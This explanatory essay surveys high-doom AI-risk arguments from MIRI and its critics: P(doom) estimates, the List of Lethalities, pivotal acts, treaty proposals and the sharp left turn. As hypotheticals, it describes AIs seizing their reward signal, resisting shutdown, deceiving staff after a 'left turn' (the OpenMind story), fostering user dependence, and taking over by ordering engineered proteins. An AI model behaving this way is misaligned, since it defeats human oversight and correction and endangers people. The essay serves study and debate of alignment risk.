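# High-Doom Agent-Foundations Pessimism: What the Beliefs Are and Which of Them Carry the Estimates

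## What do the high-doom pessimists believe, and who are they?

High-doom pessimism about artificial intelligence is the view that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at all intellectual work. The milestone before it, artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do the intellectual work humans do, across fields. People in this debate often summarize their position as a doom estimate, or P(doom), which is their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The pessimists' estimates are above 90 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 10 to 25 percent for Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and 10 to 20 percent for the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

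The group is centered on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to make smarter-than-human AI arrive sooner. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky realized within about three years that aligning such an AI would be a problem. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend, though in this debate an AI often counts as aligned if it does not kill or disempower humanity. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, left Google to join in 2014 (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). In September 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is its thesis. In a blog post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the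 computer scientist Scott Aaronson says recent events should move people towards "the full package of Yudkowskyan beliefs" even if they cannot accept all of it.

### What agent foundations research was for

MIRI spent years on agent foundations, research that seeks a mathematical theory of goals, reasoning and agency before anyone builds powerful AI, and only later began campaigning for an international halt. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, says MIRI turned to this "highly theoretical" agenda in 2013.

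Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use chess to explain what the theory would supply. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to lay out every possible continuation as a tree and work backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but anyone who understands the idea knows what a practical chess program is approximating, and so has grounds for trusting or distrusting a given shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal solution for general intelligence.

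They did not think testing could replace it. In one of their examples, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a search that mutates designs and keeps the better ones) to make an oscillator, a circuit with a steadily repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that contained only the features the experimenters thought relevant would never have produced this result, and a superintelligence would have far stranger options.

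Existing theory also had gaps. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a universal measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by how well it learns an environment and collects reward there. But Soares and Fallenstein argued that because an agent receives its reward through its observations, one near the top of the scale would probably find a way to seize control of those observations and ignore whatever the reward stood for. Another gap concerned corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its operators correct, change or shut it down. The toy version of the problem is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. The best proposal Soares and Fallenstein knew of was only a partial solution.

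They also warned in their agenda that engineers might reach superintelligence with heuristics nobody understands well, and that anyone would then be unlikely to be able to align the result. MIRI's leaders think this fairly describes deep learning, where training produces a network of trillions of numbers and the engineers cannot explain why it produces a given output. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", a statement MIRI later quoted in a strategy update. In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with its Agent Foundations team because Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time.

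### The five beliefs

If the theory will not arrive in time, the remaining option is prosaic alignment, which means aligning AI with extensions of current machine-learning methods, such as training on human feedback, AI-assisted oversight, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network). The pessimists expect it to fail. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* covers the specific technical problems, but the overall view comes down to five beliefs.

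1. There will be a sharp left turn, Soares's name for the point at which an AI's abilities start to generalize far beyond its training while its alignment fails to follow. The reason to expect such a leap in ability, which Rob Bensinger gives in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), is that general intelligence comes in bulk: evolution never selected human brains for astrophysics, and they can do it anyway.

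2. Capabilities generalize further than alignment. Training leaves an AI with rough stand-ins for the goals its makers had in mind, and these match the real thing only under conditions like those of training, whereas skill at solving problems goes on working elsewhere.

3. There is one critical try. The first time anyone runs an AI able to defeat humanity, a failure of alignment would leave nobody in a position to correct it.

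4. Prosaic alignment will not do. Its main tools reward behaviour that human judges approve of, and humans cannot judge the plans of something much smarter than they are.

5. The institutions in charge are not competent enough to cope. Soares, posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, infers this from how governments handle other emergencies, and cites the US federal government's ban on private COVID testing.

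The belief about the left turn is a forecast that AI will rapidly gain ability, while the belief about generalization is a claim about why that gain would be deadly, and could be true even if abilities grew slowly. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares connected the two by comparing AI to early humans. Someone watching early humans would have seen them eat more or less the foods that kept them healthy, and might have concluded that evolution had given them the goal of good nutrition. Their fondness for honeycomb would have been the only hint of trouble. The gap between what they liked and what was good for them became obvious only when they grew clever enough to create new options, such as junk food. On this view, an AI's behaviour before it becomes very capable is weak evidence about its behaviour afterwards.

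None of the listed beliefs implies that alignment is impossible. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told the US Senate that the institute remains hopeful that the problem can be solved in principle, though the research might take several generations. In his TED talk, Yudkowsky said he would expect success given "unlimited time and unlimited retries" (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). The pessimists doubt that this hard scientific problem will be solved in time, because they think companies are close to needing the answer.

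### Two assumptions underneath

All five beliefs lean on a pair of more general claims about minds.

The first is that an AI's intelligence does not fix its goals. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any aim. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of contraception. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction do not start to find contraceptives abhorrent. They understand the process that made them but don't want to change their desires to match it. Likewise, an AI could work out exactly what its makers meant and have no reason to care. The thesis does not show that a given AI will have bad goals, but it does mean we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent system will arrive at good ones unaided.

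The second is instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and to gain resources and power. *The Problem*, MIRI's long statement of its position, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. If someone switches the AI off, the ball is less likely to get there, so the off switch is an obstacle, like a wall across the path. A person who wants to give the AI a different goal is also an obstacle. This is true even if the AI has no fear of death or ill will, as long as it is good at getting the ball up the hill.

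The pessimists' case is much weaker if either assumption is false. If intelligence brought good goals with it, an AI that outgrew its training would correct its own aims as it became more capable, and the gap between capability and alignment would close by itself. If instrumental convergence were false, an AI with the wrong goals might just be useless, and its operators could switch it off and rebuild it, so the first critical try would matter much less.

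Critics who grant both can still question whether an AI would be the kind of agent that instrumental convergence describes, one that steers steadily towards some outcome. A system that only answers questions need not be. *The Problem* tries to close this gap by arguing that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour, because anyone carrying out a large project must keep noticing unexpected obstacles and getting round them. That is plausible for the jobs AI companies most want done, but it is an argument about what such jobs require and does not settle how far an AI's persistence on a task would extend to resisting its operators.

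### How high the estimates are, and what they assume

A doom estimate means little until one knows what it takes for granted. Let *B* be the event that someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Then

$$P(\text{ruin}) = P(\text{ruin} \mid B)\,P(B) + P(\text{ruin} \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B).$$

The probability of ruin given *B* is the conditional estimate, and most of the five beliefs affect it. The left-hand side is the unconditional estimate, which also depends on how likely *B* is. Someone who puts the conditional estimate at 95 percent and the chance of *B* at 60 percent, and sees no other danger from AI, has an unconditional estimate of 57 percent. Distrust of institutions raises both the conditional estimate and the chance of *B*, because careless companies make *B* more dangerous and weak governments make it more likely.

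The book's thesis is conditional. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, quotes its central sentence, in which the disaster follows if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". Yudkowsky has also given an unconditional estimate. Kip Currier's blog reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* profile from September 2025, whose writer recalls Yudkowsky saying when they first met that there was a 99.5 percent chance AI would kill him. Since this was a remark in conversation, it is good evidence that Yudkowsky is nearly certain but weak evidence for the exact figure.

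MIRI's official figure has a different condition. In *The Problem*, last revised in December 2025, its research leadership puts the probability of extinction "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive near-term policy response. This implies that, without intervention, they think someone will very probably build superintelligence fairly soon and that it will very probably kill everyone. Leaving aside the small contribution from worlds without *B*, the product of these two probabilities can exceed 90 percent only if each of them does.

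MIRI's wording is milder elsewhere. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) called catastrophe "the most likely outcome" of building superhuman AI with present methods, and in the Senate Bourgon used almost the same phrase about extinction. Taken literally, the phrase would be true even if the probability were much lower than 90 percent.

Soares's best-known estimate dates from July 2022, when he wrote that AGI ruin was more than 90 percent likely "in our lifetimes". This estimate is unconditional, so it already accounts for the chance that humanity might avoid the problem, for instance by learning to emulate human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI. It covers only ruin from misaligned AI, not from deliberate misuse, which he thought was a more tractable danger.

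Soares gave another estimate in October 2026, when Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, asked him on a podcast whether he saw more than a 50 percent chance that humans would not be around in ten years. "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point," Soares answered, in Gioino's account. This number is lower, but it only covers the period to about 2036, so it doesn't show that he has softened. A person can think ruin by then is somewhat likelier than not and still think ruin within a lifetime is close to certain. Soares added that he does not regard it as inevitable, which is consistent with the rest because a halt would lower the chance of *B* without changing the conditional estimate.

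It is fair to ask how anyone could be this sure about an event with no precedent. Soares replied by comparing it to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. He would be confident of losing but much less confident about which piece would deliver checkmate. Someone can therefore be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. The five beliefs are supposed to establish that humanity's position resembles that of an amateur facing Carlsen.

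Soares believes that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that only a narrow range of them lead to survival. Some people think the pessimists are instead making a wager, in which the chance of extinction is tiny but the stakes are so large that it should still govern policy. Soares had met several such people by 2022, and he answered them with "No" in a footnote to a post that year. He had also met people who thought he saw catastrophe as an unlikely outcome that humanity would somehow bring about. A convincing argument that the risk is only 1 percent would refute Soares's view but not the wager.

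## What does the 2022 "List of Lethalities" argue?

Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* in June 2022. He called its 43 numbered points a poorly organized list of rants that he had settled for after several failed attempts at something tidier. A single argument runs through the list, though readers have tended to take the points one at a time, as members of DeepMind's alignment team did when they rated their agreement with each.

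Points 1 to 9 are strategic and describe what an AI would have to be able to do, and under what conditions, for humanity to get out of danger. Points 10 to 36 are technical and give Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that no known way of training or inspecting an AI would make such an AI safe. Points 37 to 43 are about the state of the field, which he thinks is not on course to find a better way. The technical points depend heavily on the strategic ones. If humanity could get by with weak AI, it would need only techniques that work on weak AI, and many of Yudkowsky's technical worries would matter much less.

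### A modest standard for success

Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that completes one enormous task and has less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He isn't asking for a proof that an AI is safe, or for an AI that shares every human value.

Yudkowsky agrees with a common reply to the pessimists, that nobody needs perfect alignment. But he thinks partial success is unlikely, because anyone who could bring the risk of killing everyone down from near-certainty could probably get it below 5 percent with slightly more effort. On this view, nearly all the uncertainty is about whether a method works at all. He asserts this without arguing for it. Someone who expects a wide middle ground, in which a roughly aligned AI does terrible but survivable damage, could accept most of his technical points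 and still have a much lower doom estimate.

### The textbook from the future

To explain what today's researchers lack, Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that turned out to work. He thinks that if we had it, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

He takes his analogy from the history of neural networks. Each artificial neuron passes its input through an activation function, and for decades researchers mostly used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sends a correction signal backwards through the network and multiplies it by the slope of this curve at every layer. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so over ten layers this factor alone shrinks the signal at least a million times. The function that largely replaced it, the ReLU, is

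$$f(x) = \max(0, x).$$

ReLU's slope is 1 for every positive input, so the signal passes through at full strength. This fix is very simple, but the field took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects that alignment has simple solutions too, but that the first people to need them will still be using the equivalent of sigmoids.

The researchers who wrote the future textbook would have had a century and as many attempts as they needed. Today's researchers have limited time, because rival developers are close behind one another, and only one try at the first AI able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks either constraint alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards. A very long halt to AI development would remove the time limit, but the problem would still not be easy, because researchers would still have only one try.

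### The strategic dilemma

Yudkowsky's strategic argument is that any AI too weak to threaten humanity is also too weak to protect it.

Yudkowsky first argues that a powerful AI's abilities would not level off near ours. He cites DeepMind's AlphaZero, which surpassed everything humans had learned about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He also argues that such an AI would not need an army. In his example, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the results, which assemble into the first stage of a microscopic factory. He offers this as a minimum because he assumes a superintelligence would think of something better.

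Yudkowsky argues in point 4 that developers can't avoid the danger by deciding not to build AGI, because GPUs (the chips used to train AI) are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the major developers held back, weaker ones would still become able to do it later.

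Another response is to build only weak AI. Yudkowsky argues in point 5 that this is safe but does not stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. If all you want is an object that does nothing dangerous, he writes, "you could try a sponge", but a sponge will not prevent a less careful laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky argues that someone must therefore use a powerful AI to take a decisive action that prevents anyone else from building one that destroys the world. He calls this a pivotal act. His usual example is burning all GPUs. He does not recommend it, partly because an AI that used tiny machines to hunt down chips all over the world would be needlessly hard to align. He chose it as a slight overestimate of the power required, because he expected any realistic candidate to be too extreme to discuss in public.

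Yudkowsky argues that a weak and safe AI could not perform a pivotal act. If the act took so little power, he says, people could do it now without AI. They can't, because they face opponents of roughly equal ability who don't want to be stopped. An AI that could break the deadlock would have to come up with things that humans cannot. He argues that its abilities would not stay confined to the assigned task, just as nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

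The argument is easier to examine with two symbols. Let *d* be the level of ability at which a misaligned AI could kill everyone, and *p* the lowest level at which an AI could perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's claim is that

$$p \ge d.$$

If he is right, every way out of the danger involves running a system that could kill everyone and relying on its design to prevent that. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively keep it stable.

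### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online alignment reference, has a stricter definition, under which a pivotal act must make a large positive difference a billion years later. One of its examples is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. They would get through a century of thinking in under four days, so they could work on alignment without hurrying. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not qualify, because AI developers would carry on as before.

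The entry illustrates this with a deck of cards in which a black ace is a superintelligence that ruins everything and a red ace is one that goes well. A card that changes the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal, whereas a card that raises the chance of drawing a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is "highly desirable, but not pivotal". The definition is narrow to stop researchers from passing off easy work as vital through a strained chain of consequences. That is a sensible rule for choosing research projects, but it doesn't show that only a pivotal act can save the world, because enough cards worth one percentage point each would also transform the odds.

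MIRI hosts a later version of the list with the same strategic argument. It opens with the case for orthogonality and instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky took for granted in 2022, and refers to a "pivotal use" of AI.

### Could many modest steps do the same work?

The best-known reply to the list is Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that governments often fail at the kind of coordination needed to avoid building it. But he thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided, because aligned AIs could help without any single step being decisive. They could speed up alignment research, give convincing demonstrations of the danger, and use up what he calls "free energy", the openings that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

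Modest measures could add up. To use invented numbers, if the world faced a 20 percent risk of ruin every year for ten years, its chance of avoiding ruin would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If modest measures halved both the yearly risk and the length of the dangerous period, the chance would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

Yudkowsky would reject the starting figure. If the yearly risk is close to 100 percent once dangerous AI exists, halving it leaves about a 3 percent chance of surviving five years. He also doubts that mild measures would slow a rival at all. In the list, he ridicules the hope that GPT-4 could save the world by posting well-informed arguments on Twitter.

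Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), writing for MIRI's governance team, answer more patiently in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that an early AGI may not be able to solve the alignment problems of superintelligence quickly, and that a more capable one, which might solve them, is more likely to cause the catastrophe itself. They are also doubtful about using AI to strengthen society's defences, since some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker.

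The disagreement is therefore about what AI can accomplish below *d*. Christiano expects AI systems to improve gradually, and to be greatly speeding up alignment work by the time they can double the pace of AI research. The LessWrong user lc (2026), in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, thinks that four years of progress have favored Christiano. Companies train models on many short tasks, and models improve much faster at the tasks they train on than at others. According to lc, this undermines the comparison with red and blue cars, because a company could train models for safety work such as catching models that cheat.

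In the comments on lc's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that specialized training takes a model only a little beyond the general frontier, and that it is hard to train models for the conceptual research that alignment most needs because nobody can easily check the answers. If the symbols above are any guide, AI has clearly done useful work well below *d*. This counts against the idea that weak systems contribute nothing, but it doesn't show that they can do enough.

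Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) makes a related proposal that divides the work of making the decisive change among many actors. Its example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters disables any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Different states and companies would each build a part. Critch accepts that no weak act would be pivotal, but he worries that if one laboratory planned to burn everyone's GPUs, its rivals would race to get there first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to attack other companies and cross national borders, and they might one day turn on their employer.

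In a reply below the post, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that proposals sound gentler when they are vague. This is a strong answer to Critch's example, which would take about as much surveillance and force as burning the chips. It does not answer Critch's worry about a single laboratory acting alone, which Christiano shares. Christiano adds that a company powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could dictate everything else too, so governments would see it as a threat to their existence.

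### Point 4 and the campaign for a halt

The pessimists now want governments to act together. Yudkowsky said he would call the 2025 book a success if it helped bring about an effective international treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less would be a "sad little consolation prize", according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*. This is in tension with point 4, which says that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI. lc thinks the book contradicts point 4, and argues that training a leading model depends on the close cooperation of many hundreds of thousands of people, so serious governments could prevent it for well over two years.

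The wording of point 4 provides a defense, because Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by powerful actors only delays the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely "across the whole Earth". Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is meant to meet that condition. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research on better algorithms.

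The limit on research is there because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. After *t* years without such a limit, a run of

$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^{t}}\ \text{FLOP}$$

would produce a model as capable as a run at the prohibited threshold does today. This drops below 10²² after a little over four years, at which point anyone could train such a model without approval. The draft also has to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a deal between only the United States and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

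A treaty does not contradict the letter of point 4, but it is a problem for how the list uses that point. Yudkowsky's case for running a dangerous system to stop AI depends on the claim that people cannot stop it by ordinary means. A treaty would be an ordinary means that needs no new AI. Arbital lists a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case of an event on the scale of a pivotal act. If a lasting treaty is achievable, humanity does not have to gamble on a system able to kill everyone, so the claim that it must is a forecast about politics. The pessimists can consistently say that a treaty is unlikely to succeed and that it is the only option worth trying.

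The two proposals differ somewhat on how to reach a full agreement. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares advise against starting with smaller steps that let AI research continue, because they think the situation is already out of hand. Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with measures that help governments trust one another.

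Others would settle for a slower race. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 essay calling for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence". That would leave more time for alignment research, but someone would still end up running a system able to kill everyone. In the technical part of his list, Yudkowsky argues that they would not know how to make it safe.

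## Why would an AI's capabilities generalize further than its alignment?

An AI's capabilities generalize if it can solve kinds of problems it didn't meet in training, and its alignment generalizes if it keeps pursuing its makers' aims in situations they never tested. Yudkowsky claims in his list that capabilities will generalize further than alignment "once capabilities start to generalize far". In June 2022, soon after the list appeared, Soares devoted an essay to this claim, *A central AI alignment problem*, in which he described the sharp left turn.

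Soares says there that he is pessimistic because almost nobody seems to be working on the parts of alignment he considers central, including the sharp left turn. He says people misread him when they think the reason is that alignment is extraordinarily difficult. He regards it as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, much like others that humanity has solved.

### An attractor with a free parameter

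Soares expects that some team will eventually train an AI that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. The team will probably not have to train it on its most impressive feats, just as evolution did not have to select human brains for their ability to do astrophysics.

Soares thinks capabilities generalize because very different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares these lessons to the laws of arithmetic, which someone can learn by pooling and dividing bags of apples and then use to count anything else. An AI trained on enough varied problems should likewise end up with much the same general way of thinking, whichever problems they were. Soares calls this an attractor well, like a hollow that a ball rolls into from many starting points.

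Yudkowsky argues that capabilities generalize further because a learner gets feedback from the world. In a passage of his list that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he writes that "reality hits back" when a belief is wrong, because wrong beliefs lead to wrong predictions. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, gives an example. Suppose a flaw in the training data has taught an AI that the answer to a problem involving logarithms nearly always begins with the digit 2. Later the AI uses a logarithm to model a suspension bridge in a storm, and the model doesn't work. The AI finds the error and ignores its hunch the next time. It corrects itself without help from its trainers because it wants a bridge model that works.

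But the well has what Soares calls a free parameter, which is the goal the AI uses its abilities to pursue. Good thinking serves any goal, so the forces that improve an AI's thinking do not push its goal towards human aims. The Goodfire post gives a matching example. Trainers try to teach an AI to value niceness, but their raters sometimes reward flattery, and the AI comes to value seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. It may well notice this about itself. But it can judge the desire only by its other desires, and no practical failure, such as a collapsed bridge, would correct a choice that humans consider wrong, so it might drop either the flattery or the niceness.

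The argument is easier to examine in symbols. Let *O* be the set of options an AI can think of and carry out, and let *u* be its ranking of them. A capable AI chooses roughly

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in O} u(a),$$

which is the option in *O* that ranks highest under *u*. Let *v* be the ranking its makers wanted it to have. If *u* and *v* have the same favourite in every situation the makers test, the AI will have a perfect record. As it grows more able, *O* gets larger and the AI gets better at finding its favourite, but neither change brings *u* any closer to *v*, and every new option is another chance for them to disagree. How soon they disagree depends on how close together they were to begin with, and the argument so far does not settle that.

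The Goodfire post gives a reason to expect alignment to start out poor. An AI with something like human empathy might spend effort wondering whether solving ten million calculus problems is the best way to do good. It would then score worse than a stranger AI that just solved them, so training would favour the stranger one. Trainers' mistakes also do less damage to a model's skills than to its goals. Engineers who meant to have a model memorize weather data but accidentally loaded Spanish Wikipedia would still get a more knowledgeable model. These thought experiments don't show how large the effect is.

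The last step of the argument is about restraints. Developers might tolerate slightly wrong goals in an AI that they had also trained to accept shutdown and to leave most of the world alone. Soares expects this training to fail, because instrumental convergence means that an AI that reasons well will find that its restraints hinder its goals. He thinks the restraints will disappear as arithmetical mistakes do once people learn to calculate properly. That comparison assumes that a restraint is a habit imposed on the AI from outside. If an AI actually wanted its operators to stay in charge, better reasoning would help it act on that wish, and this step of the argument would fail. The problem of corrigibility is whether anyone can train an AI to have such a wish.

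### A laboratory that thinks it got lucky

Soares illustrates this with a fictional company called OpenMind. It trains AIs in video games and simulations, and they readily pursue objectives that the staff describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. The staff conclude that alignment was easy and that MIRI's worries were unfounded.

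Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this training still works because it was a lesson about accuracy. OpenMind had also trained it to accept shutdown, but that training stops working, so the AI starts trying to avoid shutdown and will deceive the staff if this helps.

Soares uses "left turn" to mean an AI gaining intelligence general enough to be dangerous, the kind humans have and chimpanzees don't. He grants that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be smarter, could cause a left turn, but he does not think it necessary. Humans can't redesign their own brains, yet they have far surpassed other animals. Whether the change must also be fast is a separate question.

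Soares is equally unimpressed by the finding that language models do as well on moral dilemmas as on other questions. He writes that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this is no reason to think enhanced chimpanzees would be more willing than enhanced squirrels to remove their own hunger once they understood what evolution had "wanted" from it.

Soares himself raises the objection that his view looks unfalsifiable. He answers that he is naming in advance the evidence he won't count, and that other things could change his mind. A technical understanding of intelligence might do it, and so might seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a left turn, though he can't say beforehand which levels. He admits that most of the warning signs he expects have already appeared, so people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late.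 This is an uncomfortable position for a forecaster, because if good behaviour is no evidence against the view, the case for it depends heavily on the reasoning and on the one precedent Soares has.

### The human precedent

The precedent is human evolution. An organism's inclusive genetic fitness is how well it spreads its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Natural selection for fitness gave our ancestors hunger and lust, which led them to spread their genes. They could not have eaten or mated for the sake of fitness, since they did not know what it was. Humans now understand fitness but, as the contraception example showed, have not changed their motives to match. Soares says they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of good food with calculations of their fitness.

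The timing matters as much as the outcome because the gap between human wants and fitness was hard to see for a long time, as in Soares's honeycomb example. In his list, Yudkowsky describes the rise of modern humans as a takeoff lasting 50,000 years, and points out that people's behavior had not yet diverged from fitness when farming arrived about 40,000 years into it.

Soares also uses the precedent against people who think a government or large company would always have an AI nearly as good as the most dangerous one and could use it to keep that one in check. He replies that some capability curves bent sharply when humans appeared, and that humans now far exceed every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He mentions several counterarguments, including that humans owe their lead to culture, but does not argue further.

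Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, responds to the objection that humans do care about their genes. He thinks it should be uncontroversial that humans don't literally optimize for fitness and regularly trade it away for other things. His pessimism depends on a more controversial claim, that if an AI valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Critics including Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace answer that evolution did rather well, since there are a great many humans and most of them still want children. Byrnes thinks the argument over whether evolution succeeded can't be settled, because evolution never had a goal and people can imagine whichever one suits their side.

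Other critics doubt that evolution resembles AI training closely enough for the analogy to be worth arguing about. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. Developers who train a network to classify pictures keep the same criterion throughout, so if the analogy holds at all, he thinks, it suggests that AIs will do what their trainers selected them to do. The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares repeats the evolution analogy in its fourth chapter. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* instead compares breeding to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers step by step during training. A breeder, unlike nature, has a particular trait in mind and can see whether the animals have it.

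*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) argues more bluntly that evolution's failure to make humans care about fitness is weak evidence about AI training, because evolution had a much harder task. Evolution shapes genomes, and a genome only lays down the plan for a brain, which then has to learn everything during a lifetime. Perhaps no genome could make every adult in every environment care about something as abstract as fitness. AI training adjusts the finished "brain" directly. The essay also argues that we should now rely on direct information about how trained AIs behave. Similarly, nobody would estimate the casualties of the Russo-Ukrainian war from the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people when direct information about that war is available.

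The essay concedes that selecting for one thing can produce a creature that wants another, which matters because some people deny that this can happen. But the concession shows only that such a mismatch is possible, and the pessimists' estimates depend on it being nearly certain.

### Did human ability really jump?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the pessimists have misunderstood why humans took off. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, starts from the fact that animals learn a great deal during their lives and then die, and nearly all of it dies with them. Only the small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Human culture got round this by letting each generation hand some of its learning on. Pope estimates how much difference this made by supposing that a brain makes two learning updates a second over a generation of 20 years, and that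 only one part in ten thousand of what people learn survives in the culture:

$$2 \times \left(20 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}\right) \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 10^{5}.$$

Evolution makes one update per generation, so culture changes about 100,000 times faster. Pope argues that human brains had been improving smoothly all along, and that human capabilities rose suddenly once people's learning was no longer lost.

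AI training has no comparable waste to recover. Developers already put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than starting millions of small learners, letting each make a billion updates, and deleting them all. To repeat what happened in evolution, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose own training signal contains no reference to human aims, give it about a billion times the resources of the outer training process, and let it run without supervision. Pope compares this to a car company whose vehicles explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a problem other manufacturers don't need to worry about even though they have plenty of others.

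Pope also rejects evolution as a precedent for failures of alignment. On the pessimists' account, humans were trained by evolution on the savannah and now live in a world with supermarkets. He points out that a modern person's brain learns from scratch in the modern world, so it is the product of a different training run from the one that produced a savannah brain.

Pope thinks AI could still improve very quickly if AIs took over AI research or sought out new training data. To judge whether alignment would survive, he pairs eight alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, with eleven recent capability advances and expects no combination to clash disastrously. A company that changes its network architecture may have to find new settings for its feedback training, but the training won't become useless. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure,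 as many interpretability methods do. He also worries more about AIs that refine their own training data, because data shape a model's values far more than its architecture does.

One critic replied that all eleven advances were small, and that the worry is about large ones. That seems right, and Pope urged people to measure the interference, since he was only predicting it. His account of culture considerably weakens the idea that human history shows general ability arriving in a leap. It does less to weaken the argument about the attractor and its free parameter, because if an AI learns the same lessons about accurate thinking from very different tasks, it does so whether the learning takes a week or ten years.

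### How much depends on a sudden leap?

In August 2022, members of DeepMind's alignment team already split the sharp left turn into three hypotheses, in work that one of them, Vika (2022), included in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*. The hypotheses are that an AI's abilities will generalize to many domains, that alignment techniques that used to work will fail during the transition, and that humans will be unable to step in, either because they don't notice or because they can't solve the problem in time. They listed two further ideas as optional, that all the abilities generalize at the same moment and that the change is abrupt.

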